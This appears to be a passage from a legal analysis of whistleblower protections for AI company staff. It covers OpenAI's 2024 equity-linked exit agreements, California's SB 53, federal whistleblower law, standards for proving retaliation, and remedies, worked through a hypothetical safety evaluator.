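Private AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity that vests (becomes the employee's own) over several years. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI was using vested equity to keep departing employees quiet. Its exit agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity that could be worth millions of dollars.

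Severance agreements commonly include a non-disparagement clause, which is a promise not to criticise the company. The employee normally gets something new in return, such as several months' pay. OpenAI instead threatened to take away pay that people had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign the agreement when he left OpenAI that April. He expected to lose equity that he estimated at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. By refusing, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI and to discuss the agreement itself, which colleagues who had signed could not safely do.

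Sam Altman responded to Piper's article on May 18, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He also said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that Vox then published documents in which Altman and other senior executives had signed off on the equity terms. The signatures show that the terms had gone through the company's leadership, though not that each signatory had read every clause.

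On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, and Kokotajlo kept his after all. A spokesperson apologised for not changing the language sooner, according to NBC Los Angeles. The company dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them, Quartz reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees.

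If Altman's account is right, OpenAI never carried out the threat, but employees had to decide whether to sign without knowing that. A company can also punish former employees without cancelling their equity. People who own shares in a private company can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale, and Vox reported that OpenAI's documents let it exclude former employees from these sales.

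In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said the agreements could penalise staff who raised concerns with federal regulators, and made staff give up their right to government whistleblower payments. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, also wrote to Altman about the non-disparagement clauses.

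### The right to warn

The open letter that Kokotajlo and twelve others published on June 4, 2024 was partly a response to these agreements. Eleven of the signatories had worked or still worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six of them, including all four current OpenAI employees, signed anonymously. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024), they argued that existing whistleblower law was inadequate because it concentrated on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

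- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested benefits
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

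The signatories agreed that staff should use an anonymous channel first if an adequate one exists. Until one does, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public.

The third and fourth principles treat trade secrets and other confidential information differently. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, defined trade secrets as information that a rival could use to copy a company's systems. Confidential information is broader and includes internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. An employee could reveal that managers had skipped a safety test without helping a rival, but a typical confidentiality agreement covers both kinds of information.

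Companies have adopted the first principle most fully. OpenAI reversed its policy, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) records that Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. The second principle has been met only in part, because the anonymous channel in SB 53 reaches a company's directors but not an independent organisation.

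OpenAI's policy rejects the other two. It treats leaks to the media as misconduct, and only its appendix for staff in the European Union acknowledges that the law may protect public disclosure. After the 2024 reversal, Jacob Hilton, another signatory, warned that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages," according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. An employee who goes to a newspaper today could still be fired and sued.

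### Legal limits on silence

The complaint to the SEC relied on Rule 21F-17, which the commission adopted in 2011, after the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids anyone to "impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that allowed former staff to contact regulators but made them give up any whistleblower award. The whistleblowers made a similar complaint about OpenAI's waiver.

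The rule protects only communications with the SEC about securities law, so it does not help an evaluator who wants to tell a health agency or the California Attorney General about a pathogen risk. An employee also cannot easily enforce the rule herself, because enforcement is largely up to the SEC.

Federal trade secret law offers a second protection in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress enacted in 2016. It gives people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosing a secret in a court filing made under seal. Employees who sue over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation can give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case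 if they file any document containing it under seal.

Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that omits it can still sue an employee who discloses a secret, but cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from her under the federal statute.

The immunity has several gaps. As worded, it does not cover an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, even if the danger is a catastrophic risk under SB 53. It covers liability under trade secret law, so a company may argue that it can still sue for breach of contract. It does not stop a company from dismissing the employee, and it does not excuse unlawful access to files. The employee may also have to prove that she qualifies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed documents and given them to his lawyer. A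 federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the court did not yet have the facts needed to establish the immunity.

SB 53 is better suited to warnings about AI. Section 1107.1(a), reproduced by FindLaw, forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 to a listed recipient. Subdivision (b) bars it from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by section 1102.5. Section 1102.5 already prohibited such rules and policies for every employee but did not expressly mention contracts.

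Both subdivisions depend on the word "prevents". A clause that forbids reports to the Attorney General clearly prevents them, and one that requires the company's permission first very probably does. It is less clear whether a clause prevents a report if it allows the report but lets the company exclude the employee from share sales afterwards. The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally supports the employee's case, as does the separate ban on retaliation. It is also unclear whether the subdivisions protect people who sign exit papers after their last day. A company could argue that they are no longer covered employees, although a court might be reluctant to let it avoid the ban on preventing reports by waiting a day.

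### Void clauses and unlawful clauses

Some laws make a silencing clause void, which means a court will not enforce it. Others make it unlawful to include the clause at all. This matters because most silencing clauses never reach a court. If the clause is void but legal to include, an employee told not to contact a regulator has to know that it is void, or pay a lawyer to tell her, and then risk a lawsuit by breaking it. The company risks little by including it, since the worst outcome is usually that a court ignores it.

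When a law forbids a contract clause, a regulator can act against a company for using it before anyone has stayed silent because of it. The SEC did this in its first case under Rule 21F-17, against the engineering company KBR in 2015. KBR had required witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could be dismissed for discussing the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had kept from reporting and no attempt by KBR to enforce it, but the company still paid a $130,000 penalty.

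Section 1107.1(a) also forbids the clause itself. However, LawAI notes that the Labor Commissioner can impose fines of at most $10,000 per violation of the whistleblower provisions, which is trivial for a large developer.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill, would take the weaker approach. It provides that no contract, policy or condition of employment may waive or alter the rights it creates, but it does not expressly forbid employers to ask staff to sign such a waiver. AIWI reads the bill as preventing an employer from enforcing a confidentiality agreement once an employee has made a protected disclosure. AIWI proposes adding a rule, modelled on Rule 21F-17, that employers may not impede, restrict or discourage protected reports. "Discourage" would cover many clauses that arguably do not "prevent" a report under SB 53. Honest employers could easily comply by adding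 a plain exception to their standard agreements.

### Compulsory arbitration

Many American employers require new staff to agree to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears any later dispute instead of a judge and jury. Employees keep their legal rights in arbitration. In California, under *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000), the arbitrator must be neutral and give written reasons, each side must be able to obtain adequate evidence, and the employer must pay the costs particular to arbitration.

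Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, and some employees welcome the privacy. But hearings are usually closed, appeals are very limited and the decision sets no precedent. This particularly disadvantages safety staff relying on SB 53, because courts have not yet decided who is a covered employee or what counts as a single incident. If most disputes go to arbitration, employees may wait many years for public answers.

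SB 53 doesn't mention arbitration, and the legislature would have had trouble banning it. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration agreements enforceable except on grounds that apply to contracts generally, such as fraud. The US Supreme Court has held that states may not single out arbitration for worse treatment.

California tried to work within this rule in 2019 by passing AB 51, which prohibited employers from requiring arbitration as a condition of employment but left signed agreements enforceable. The state argued that federal law protected signed agreements but did not stop California from regulating how employers obtained them. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states rejected this argument by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that penalising employers for making arbitration agreements discourages arbitration just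 as effectively as refusing to enforce the agreements.

In 2010 Congress made an exception to the Federal Arbitration Act for whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so arbitration agreements signed before a dispute can't be enforced against those claims. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do something similar. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, employees could not surrender their rights under the Act through forced arbitration.

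The bill refers to agreements that require arbitration "prior to seeking relief" from the Department of Labor or a court, so an employer might argue that it does not cover agreements to arbitrate instead of going to court. The argument is weak, because the bill also guarantees a jury trial and provides that no contract may alter its remedies. But the Supreme Court has often demanded clear language before finding an exception to the Federal Arbitration Act, and Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the clearer Sarbanes-Oxley wording. The bill's exception would cover only claims under the bill, so an employee might have to bring her federal claim in court and her California claims in arbitration.

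Employees have two other ways to avoid arbitration. A public authority that did not sign the arbitration agreement can still sue the employer, as the US Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), although the authority decides which cases to bring. The agreement may also not be a binding contract. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) cites a 2012 case in which a California appeal court declined to enforce an arbitration clause in a handbook that, by its own terms, was not meant to create a contract. A company may therefore be unable to enforce an arbitration clause in a handbook that it denies is a contract.

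### The evaluator's confidentiality agreement

Suppose the evaluator signed an agreement never to disclose non-public information about the company's models without written consent, with no exception for reports to government. Her memo to her manager does not breach it because the information stayed inside the company, and neither does her refusal to sign the safety report, which disclosed nothing.

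Her letter to the California Attorney General breaches the agreement as written, but section 1107.1(a) prohibits the company from enforcing the agreement against a letter the section protects. If she signed after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the company also broke the law by entering into the agreement in that form. The trade secret immunity should cover the letter too, provided she sent it in confidence and solely to report a suspected violation. She should therefore state explicitly that she suspects a breach of SB 53, as well as describing the danger.

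The agreement does apply to the results she showed the outside evaluation group. The group is neither a government official nor her lawyer, so she has no immunity. She could point out that the agreement unlawfully barred reports to the Attorney General, but a court would probably disregard that part and enforce the rest. The company could sue her as well as dismiss her. Its trade secret claim would be weaker if she had shared only the finding that the model exceeded the company's limit, without the test methods or design details. The immunity would have protected her if she had shown all the results to her own lawyer in confidence and asked the lawyer to send them to the Attorney General.

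After dismissing her, the company might offer severance pay if she gives up her claims and promises not to criticise it. She can validly agree to both, but the company can't lawfully use the agreement to stop her telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. If it instead threatened to take away her vested equity unless she signed, she could argue that it was withholding pay she had already earned. California forbids employers to demand a release of claims in exchange for wages that are due, though courts have disagreed about when equity counts as wages.

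In the variant about teenage users, the agreement restricts her much more. She knows of no catastrophic risk and no violation of law, so neither subdivision of section 1107.1 limits what the company can make her sign, and the trade secret immunity does not apply. A court might still refuse, on public policy grounds, to punish her for writing to the Attorney General, but she could not count on it. If her employer had a policy like OpenAI's, its promise not to retaliate would cover her memo, because emotional dependence among teenagers is a risk of harm to customers. To enforce that promise, she would have to persuade a court that it was part of her contract, despite the at-will letter she had signed.

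## Proving that the objection caused the dismissal

An employee whose report the law protects still loses her case if the report had nothing to do with her dismissal. Companies seldom write down that they are dismissing someone for objecting, so a judge or jury usually has to infer the reason from the circumstances. The outcome often depends on which side has to prove what, and how convincingly. Most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a fact is more likely true than not. Some whistleblower statutes require clear and convincing evidence from the employer, which in California means that the fact is highly probable.

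### The search for one true reason

The oldest method comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a discrimination case that the US Supreme Court decided in 1973. Courts later adapted it to retaliation claims. The employee first shows that she did something the law protects, that her employer then acted against her, and that there was a causal link between the two. The employer must then produce evidence of a legitimate reason, but it doesn't have to prove that this was its real reason. If it produces that evidence, the employee must prove that the stated reason was a pretext for retaliation.

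The *McDonnell Douglas* method works well enough if the employer had a single reason and the parties disagree about what it was, but badly if a manager was furious about a memo and also sincerely believed that its author had broken a security rule. The Supreme Court of California pointed out in *Harris v. Santa Monica* (2013) that the method assumes one true reason and leaves jurors without an answer when they find two.

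Safety staff may still have to deal with the *McDonnell Douglas* test. California judges often use it in public policy cases when an employer asks them to end the case before trial. Federal courts have also applied it to claims under New York's section 740, which sets no burdens of its own.

### A substantial motivating reason

Wynona Harris was a probationary bus driver for the city of Santa Monica. She had two accidents that the city considered preventable, and twice failed to warn her supervisor in time that she would miss the start of a shift. On May 12, 2005, she told him she was pregnant, and by her account he seemed displeased. Four days later, he received a list of probationary drivers who were not meeting the city's standards. Her name was on it, and she worked her last shift that week.

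A jury found, by nine votes to three, that Harris's pregnancy was a motivating reason for her dismissal, and awarded her $177,905. The Supreme Court of California agreed with a lower court that the award should be overturned. Harris had to show that discrimination was a substantial factor in the decision, not just that it played some part. Even then, the city could avoid paying damages or reinstating her if it proved, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it would have dismissed her at the time for lawful reasons alone. Lawyers call this the same-decision defence. In a discrimination case, a court may still order an employer that proves this defence to stop discriminating and to pay the employee's legal fees.

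*Harris* interpreted California's discrimination statute, but courts have extended its standard to public policy claims. The model instruction for those claims, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2430. Wrongful Discharge in Violation of Public Policy* (2025), requires the protected act to have been a "substantial motivating reason" for the dismissal. Haight Brown & Bonesteel's *Heightened Causation Standard in Wrongful Termination Case Affirmed* describes a 2014 case in which a nurse reported that a supervisor had sexually harassed him. The hospital investigated and dismissed them both. The appeal court held that the trial judge had set the nurse's burden too low by leaving out the word "substantial".

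That court thought it would be "nonsensical" to use one standard for the discrimination statute and another for a tort claim based on the same policy. AI safety staff's public policy claims would usually rest on whistleblower or safety statutes that require less proof from the employee, so their lawyers could use the same logic to argue that the tort should require less too. But the model instruction has one standard for every public policy claim, so staff should expect to have to meet it.

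### A contributing factor

Wallen Lawson stocked and promoted PPG's paint in Lowe's home improvement stores in Southern California. He alleged that in the spring of 2017 his supervisor, Clarence Moore, ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had requested. Lowe's would then have to sell it at a deep discount, and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to PPG's ethics hotline and told Moore that he would not take part. PPG eventually told Moore to stop but left him in charge of Lawson, who was missing sales targets and on a performance improvement plan. Some months later Moore and Moore's supervisor recommended dismissing Lawson, and PPG dismissed him.

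A federal trial judge applied *McDonnell Douglas* and ruled for PPG before trial, because Lawson could not show that the company's complaints about his performance were a pretext. The appeals court then asked the Supreme Court of California which test governs claims under section 1102.5. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (2022), Justice Kruger wrote for a unanimous court that the legislature had set the test in 2003, when it added section 1102.6 to the Labor Code.

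Under section 1102.6, the employee must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that retaliation was a contributing factor in the dismissal. Kruger quoted a federal definition of a contributing factor as one that "tends to affect in any way" the outcome. Lawson could therefore concede that his sales were poor and still meet his burden, provided his complaints also contributed to his dismissal. Once the employee meets this burden, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons."

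PPG objected that this would send too many meritless claims to trial. Kruger replied that employers can raise the same-decision defence before trial, and that anyone who thinks the employee's burden is too light should raise that with the legislature. The defence also protects employers more here than in a discrimination case. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2025), an employer that proves this defence avoids liability entirely.

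SB 53 uses the same test. Section 1107.1(g) repeats section 1102.6 almost word for word, but it covers only civil actions, while section 1102.6 also covers administrative proceedings.

Federal law on investor fraud works the same way. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had to certify that his reports on mortgage-backed securities were independent and reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to skew them. The supervisor, who had recently given Murray a strong review, told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him. UBS fired Murray, who sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and won at trial. An appeals court set the verdict aside because the judge had not required the jury to find retaliatory intent.

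In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee must prove that his report contributed to the dismissal, but not that his employer felt hostility towards him. This matters in a company where managers may like and respect an evaluator whose reports keep delaying releases. According to the law firm Ogletree's summary, Justice Alito added in a separate opinion that the employee must still show that the report was one of the reasons for the decision. When Kruger wrote in *Lawson* that section 1102.6 requires proof of retaliatory intent, she probably meant only that the report must have been one of the employer's reasons.

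In February 2025 the appeals court in New York set Murray's verdict aside again, this time because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The federal appeals court for California defines the term in almost the same words. An employee with a Sarbanes-Oxley claim may therefore have to prove a little more in New York than in San Francisco.

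The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would adopt these burdens of proof by referring to section 42121(b) of title 49 of the US Code, an aviation statute that also supplies the Sarbanes-Oxley test. The US Senate text applies them only to complaints before the Department of Labor. An employee can go to court if the department has not decided within 180 days, but the paragraph on court actions does not mention burdens of proof.

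An employer could exploit the bill's silence on which burdens of proof apply in court. The bill forbids retaliation "because of" a protected act, and in a 2009 age discrimination case the US Supreme Court held that those words required the employee to prove that she would have kept her job if not for the forbidden reason. An employee could answer that Congress probably didn't intend to make her case harder to prove just because the department was slow. The sponsors could copy the sentence in Sarbanes-Oxley that applies the same burdens in court as in the department's proceedings.

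| Claim | Employee's burden | Employer's same-decision burden |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy tort (California) | Substantial motivating reason | Preponderance |
| Section 1102.5 | Contributing factor | Clear and convincing |
| SB 53, section 1107.1 | Contributing factor | Clear and convincing |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Contributing factor | Clear and convincing |
| Federal AI bill, Labor Department | Contributing factor | Clear and convincing |
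| Federal AI bill, court | Not stated | Not stated |

### California's 90-day presumption

Since January 2024, California has presumed retaliation in some cases if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of her protected act. The presumption comes from SB 497, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2023. The bill amended three sections of the Labor Code, including section 1102.5, and lawyers sometimes describe the presumption as applying to all three, as in the California Public Agency Labor & Employment Blog's *New Year, New Rebuttable Presumption!* (2024).

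The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protected employee conduct* (2023) describes the original bill as applying the presumption of retaliation only to claims under the state's Equal Pay Act and section 98.6, a general ban on retaliation for exercising rights under the Labor Code. The final text kept that limit. Section 98.6 also protects the conduct described in the chapter that contains section 1102.5, so an employee who reports a violation of law can claim the presumption by suing under both sections.

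The presumption probably does not cover a claim that rests only on section 1107.1. SB 53 put that section in a new chapter, which section 98.6 does not mention, and gave it no presumption of its own. The California Legislature did include one in *Cal. Lab. Code § 2105*, which gives a 90-day presumption to warehouse employees who complain about work quotas. An evaluator who reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law must therefore prove causation without a presumption. If her report also covers a suspected breach of SB 53, she can use section 1102.5 and the presumption that comes with it.

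It is unsettled how much the presumption helps employees, because SB 497 does not specify which of two kinds it creates. Under California's Evidence Code, a weak presumption disappears once the employer produces contrary evidence, while a strong one requires the employer to disprove the presumed fact. Employees can argue for the strong kind because the code reserves it for presumptions that serve a public policy, such as encouraging people to use their rights. According to the employment law blog, the main effect is likely to be that more claims survive early attempts to end them, which even the weak kind would achieve. But an employee dismissed three weeks after a memo often has enough evidence to get that far without the presumption, and neither kind makes the same-decision defence harder to prove.

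### Evidence of the reason

Suspicious timing is usually the easiest evidence to find. In his suit against xAI, Devin Kim stresses that he lost his job just before he was due to present his safety work to the company's leaders. But timing is weaker evidence if the employer was already moving towards dismissal. In *Harris*, the city had investigated the employee's second missed shift before she mentioned her pregnancy. A safety employee who receives a poor review in March and objects to a release in April will face the same difficulty.

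Past reviews help to establish whether the employer's dissatisfaction or the employee's objection came first. Murray's strong review made a sudden loss of confidence in him hard to explain. PPG managers scored Lawson on store visits, and he got the highest possible rating on the first visit, the only one Moore did not attend. His scores then fell. PPG could cite the drop as evidence of poor work, but Lawson could reply that Moore, whom he had accused of fraud, was scoring him. This problem is hard to avoid in a small safety team, where the manager who rates an evaluator is often the one who wants to ship the model.

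How an employer treated other employees is relevant to the same-decision defence. In *Murray*, the U.S. Supreme Court framed the question as whether the employer would have done the same to an "otherwise identical employee" who had not made a report. If a company only warned three engineers who broke a rule, it will struggle to show that it would have dismissed a fourth for breaking the same rule if that engineer had never objected.

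Changes in the company's explanation also count against it. If a manager tells an evaluator that her job was cut in a reorganisation, and the company's lawyers later say she was dismissed for a security breach, jurors may conclude that neither reason was the real one. An at-will employer can avoid this because it does not have to give her a reason when it dismisses her. If it gives none, she has no earlier explanation to compare with the one its lawyers offer later.

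Remarks can be evidence even if the speaker did not make the decision to dismiss. Cooley's *Stray Remarks May Be Considered Evidence of Discrimination in California* describes a suit against Google in which the state's supreme court refused to exclude such remarks automatically. The law firm Severson & Werson summarises a case against Toyota in which the employer's stated reason was genuine, but the employee could still go to trial because a senior supervisor who had made hostile remarks might have influenced the decision. At an AI company, the equivalent would probably be a chat message complaining that an evaluator "keeps blocking launches".

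Finally, a report cannot have caused a dismissal if nobody involved in the decision knew or suspected that the employee had made it. The anonymous channel that SB 53 requires makes retaliation less likely, but if it happens anyway, the employee has to prove that her managers knew or suspected the report was hers. Lawson's hotline complaints were anonymous, but he had also told Moore directly that he would not mistint paint. Signing and dating at least one objection makes an employee's case easier to prove, but she loses the protection of anonymity.

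### Accusations of mishandling information

Safety staff are unusually easy to accuse of mishandling information because their work is largely obtaining and sharing it. An evaluator may need access to unreleased models, logs of dangerous conversations and details of safeguards. She copies outputs into reports and discusses them with other teams and sometimes with approved outside specialists. Confidentiality rules tend to be broad, so almost anyone who does this work for a year will break one, perhaps by saving a file in the wrong folder or describing a result to a contractor in slightly too much detail. A company that wants to dismiss her can often find a real breach by searching its records. NPR reported that OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed in the autumn of 2026 of mishandling sensitive information.

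The alleged breach is sometimes genuine. Safety staff handle some of the most dangerous material in the company, and a developer would be reckless to ignore serious breaches by them. Employers also have good reason to treat a leak from a safety team more severely than one from the sales department. The contributing-factor test therefore matters so much to safety staff because it does not require them to show that the breach was invented.

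The question is harder if the company discovers the breach only because the employee objected. Suppose managers receive a critical memo, search its author's messages and find that she sent a test result to a friend at another laboratory. Under section 1102.6 the employer must prove that it would have dismissed her even if she had not made the protected report, and the Judicial Council of California instructs jurors to ask whether it would have done so "at that time". Read literally, the statute favours her, because without the memo the company would not have searched her messages and found the breach.

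The company would prefer the comparison in *Murray*. It would ask jurors to imagine an employee who sent the same message, and whose managers found out, but who had never written a memo. This reading has a practical advantage, because an objection should not give someone immunity for a serious leak, but it also rewards a company for searching the files of everyone who objects. A sensible compromise would be to treat the breach as an independent reason if the company would have investigated any employee on the same evidence, but not if it searched her files to find grounds for dismissing her.

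### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president who led its product policy team, which writes the rules on how people may use the company's products. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report, republished by Mint as *OpenAI executive who opposed 'adult mode' fired for sexual discrimination*, Beiermeister had told colleagues that she opposed a planned feature that would let adults generate erotica in ChatGPT, and that she feared it would harm users. She also said that OpenAI's measures against child exploitation content were not effective enough and that the company could not adequately keep adult material away from teenagers.

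OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false." OpenAI said through a spokeswoman that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Sayidali and colleagues use the case to argue that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders can't, because the evidence is in the company's files, but Beiermeister could demand those files in a lawsuit. Under section 1102.5, she would have to prove that her objections contributed to her dismissal, but not that the accusation of discrimination was false. Useful evidence would include the date and origin of the discrimination complaint, any messages about her opposition to the feature, and records showing whether the executives who wanted to launch it took part in dismissing her.

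She would first have to show that she had made a protected report. A feature for adults can be lawful, so opposing it resembles a disagreement over policy. Her warning about child exploitation content is more likely to qualify because that material is illegal, but a complaint that safeguards are inadequate does not necessarily disclose a violation. She would also need to have raised her concerns with someone who had authority over her or the power to investigate.

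OpenAI says publicly that her objections played no part in the dismissal. Several other employees raised concerns about the feature, and if they kept their jobs, that would support OpenAI's account. She could answer that a vice-president's opposition was a greater obstacle than theirs. If a jury found that her objections had contributed, OpenAI would have to prove it highly probable that it would have dismissed an equally senior executive for the same conduct even if that executive had supported the feature. A careful investigation and a record of similar dismissals would help OpenAI considerably. Employers have a legal duty to deal with discrimination, so a well-supported finding of discrimination would be a strong reason to dismiss her, independent of her objections. That reason would be weak if the investigation was hurried and began after she objected.

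### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Sometimes the parties disagree about whether there was a dismissal. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. In late 2020, managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with a list of conditions and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google could not meet them. Google answered that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. She has always maintained that Google fired her.

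An employee who offers to discuss a leaving date has not clearly resigned with immediate effect, so a court could treat an abrupt end to the job as a dismissal. The employer would argue that it had only brought the date forward. Whether the employee was dismissed or resigned matters most in a public policy claim, which requires a discharge. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation of any kind, which could include cutting short someone's last weeks at work. A safety employee who threatens to resign unless managers delay a release gives them the chance to accept the resignation.

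### The evaluator's proof

The evaluator lost her job 21 days after her memo, and the company says she mishandled confidential information. In the main case she did, by showing her results to an outside group without permission.

Under *McDonnell Douglas*, the memo and the three-week gap would establish her initial case, and the company would then produce evidence of the disclosure. She would have to prove that the disclosure was not the real reason for her dismissal, which is difficult when she did make it and the company's rules plainly forbade it. If jurors believed that managers were angry about both the memo and the disclosure, she would probably lose.

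On those facts, she could win a public policy claim by showing that the memo was a substantial reason for the dismissal. The company would still avoid damages if it proved that it would more likely than not have dismissed her for the disclosure alone. Under sections 1102.5 and 1107.1, she would need to show only that the memo contributed to the dismissal, and the company would have to prove it highly probable that it would have dismissed her anyway.

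Suppose that in the previous two years the company caught six employees sharing test results with outsiders, dismissed two and warned the other four. After hearing this, the jury finds a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed the evaluator even if she had never objected. That finding meets the company's burden in the tort claim, so she recovers no damages, but it does not meet the company's burden under the two statutes, so she wins those claims. If the company had dismissed all six employees, it would probably defeat all three claims.

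Her letter to the Attorney General strengthens her case only if managers knew or suspected that she had sent it. She can also use the 90-day presumption for her section 1102.5 claim by suing under section 98.6. She probably does not need it, because the memo, the timing and the managers' wish to release the model already make an adequate initial case.

Now suppose that she never contacted the outside group and broke no rule, but the company accuses her of mishandling information because a colleague mistakenly reported that she had. The *McDonnell Douglas* test becomes much easier for her to meet, since jurors who think that managers invented the charge can infer that they were hiding a forbidden reason. But if the company sincerely believed the charge and dismissed her for it, the charge was not a pretext, even if the belief was unreasonable.

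The same honest mistake would make it harder for her to show in a public policy claim that the memo was a substantial reason for her dismissal. The Judicial Council of California cites a ruling that jurors should usually decide whether an employer investigated adequately, so she could stress that nobody had checked the access logs or asked her for an explanation. Under the two statutes, the company would have to prove it highly probable that it would have dismissed someone on one colleague's unchecked word even if that person had never objected, which few companies could do.

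In the variant about teenage users, a Californian evaluator's memo is not protected, so her case does not reach these tests. Under the federal bill, it would matter whether the memo caused her dismissal. If she took her claim from the Department of Labor to court, the outcome could depend on the missing sentence about burdens of proof.

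## Remedies and deadlines

An employee who proves that her employer dismissed her for a protected report can win very different sums depending on the law. The table compares the three California claims with the pending federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| Remedy | Public policy tort | Section 1102.5 | SB 53, section 1107.1 | Federal AI bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pay | Yes | Yes | Not listed, but likely | Doubled, with interest |
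| Reinstatement | Rarely | Possible | By injunction | Yes |
| Damages for distress | Yes | Yes | Not listed, but likely | Likely |
| Punitive damages | Yes, for serious misconduct | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Legal fees | Usually no | Court may award them | Court may award them | Yes |
| Civil penalty | No | Up to $10,000 | None of its own | No |

### Damages and fees

The tort is the only one of the four that clearly allows punitive damages, which punish the employer instead of compensating the employee. In California, the employee must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and trace it to an officer, a director or a senior manager. A retaliatory dismissal is not enough by itself, but the claim for punitive damages is much stronger if an executive invented a security breach to discredit an evaluator. The tort's main weakness is that each side usually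 pays its own lawyers, so legal fees may take up much of the award.

According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), an employer that violates section 1102.5 owes damages and a civil penalty, and since 2021 may also owe the employee's legal fees. The employment lawyer Smith (2026) writes that the right to fees made many sound claims worth bringing. An employee who also wants punitive damages usually adds a tort claim based on the same violation.

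Section 1107.1 provides for legal fees and injunctions but does not mention damages. LawAI expects employees to recover damages, and a court would probably agree, since the section refers to civil actions and successful plaintiffs. The section makes its remedies cumulative, so an employee can also bring a public policy claim and any other claim that applies, though courts will not compensate her twice for the same loss.

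Under the US Senate bill, an employee who wins must receive reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal fees. These remedies closely match those in the U.S. Code's *Anti-Money Laundering Act*, which protects people who report money laundering. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates complaints under that Act and would probably apply the AI bill in the same way. OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025) allows damages for emotional distress, counts lost bonuses, raises and benefits as back pay, and takes into account what the employee earned elsewhere in the meantime.

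Existing federal laws provide weaker remedies. Sarbanes-Oxley does not double back pay, and Dodd-Frank doubles it only for people who have reported to the SEC. The National Labor Relations Board can order back pay and reinstatement, but not punitive damages, for employees punished for acting together.

### The evaluator's lost pay

The evaluator earns $280,000 a year in salary and another $280,000 in vesting equity, so she would lose $420,000 of each if she were out of work for 18 months. The federal bill would double back pay, so the award would be $840,000 if only salary counts as back pay and $1,680,000 if equity counts too.

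A court could also treat the equity as part of her compensatory damages, which the bill does not double. She would then receive $840,000 for salary and $420,000 for equity, or $1,260,000 in total.

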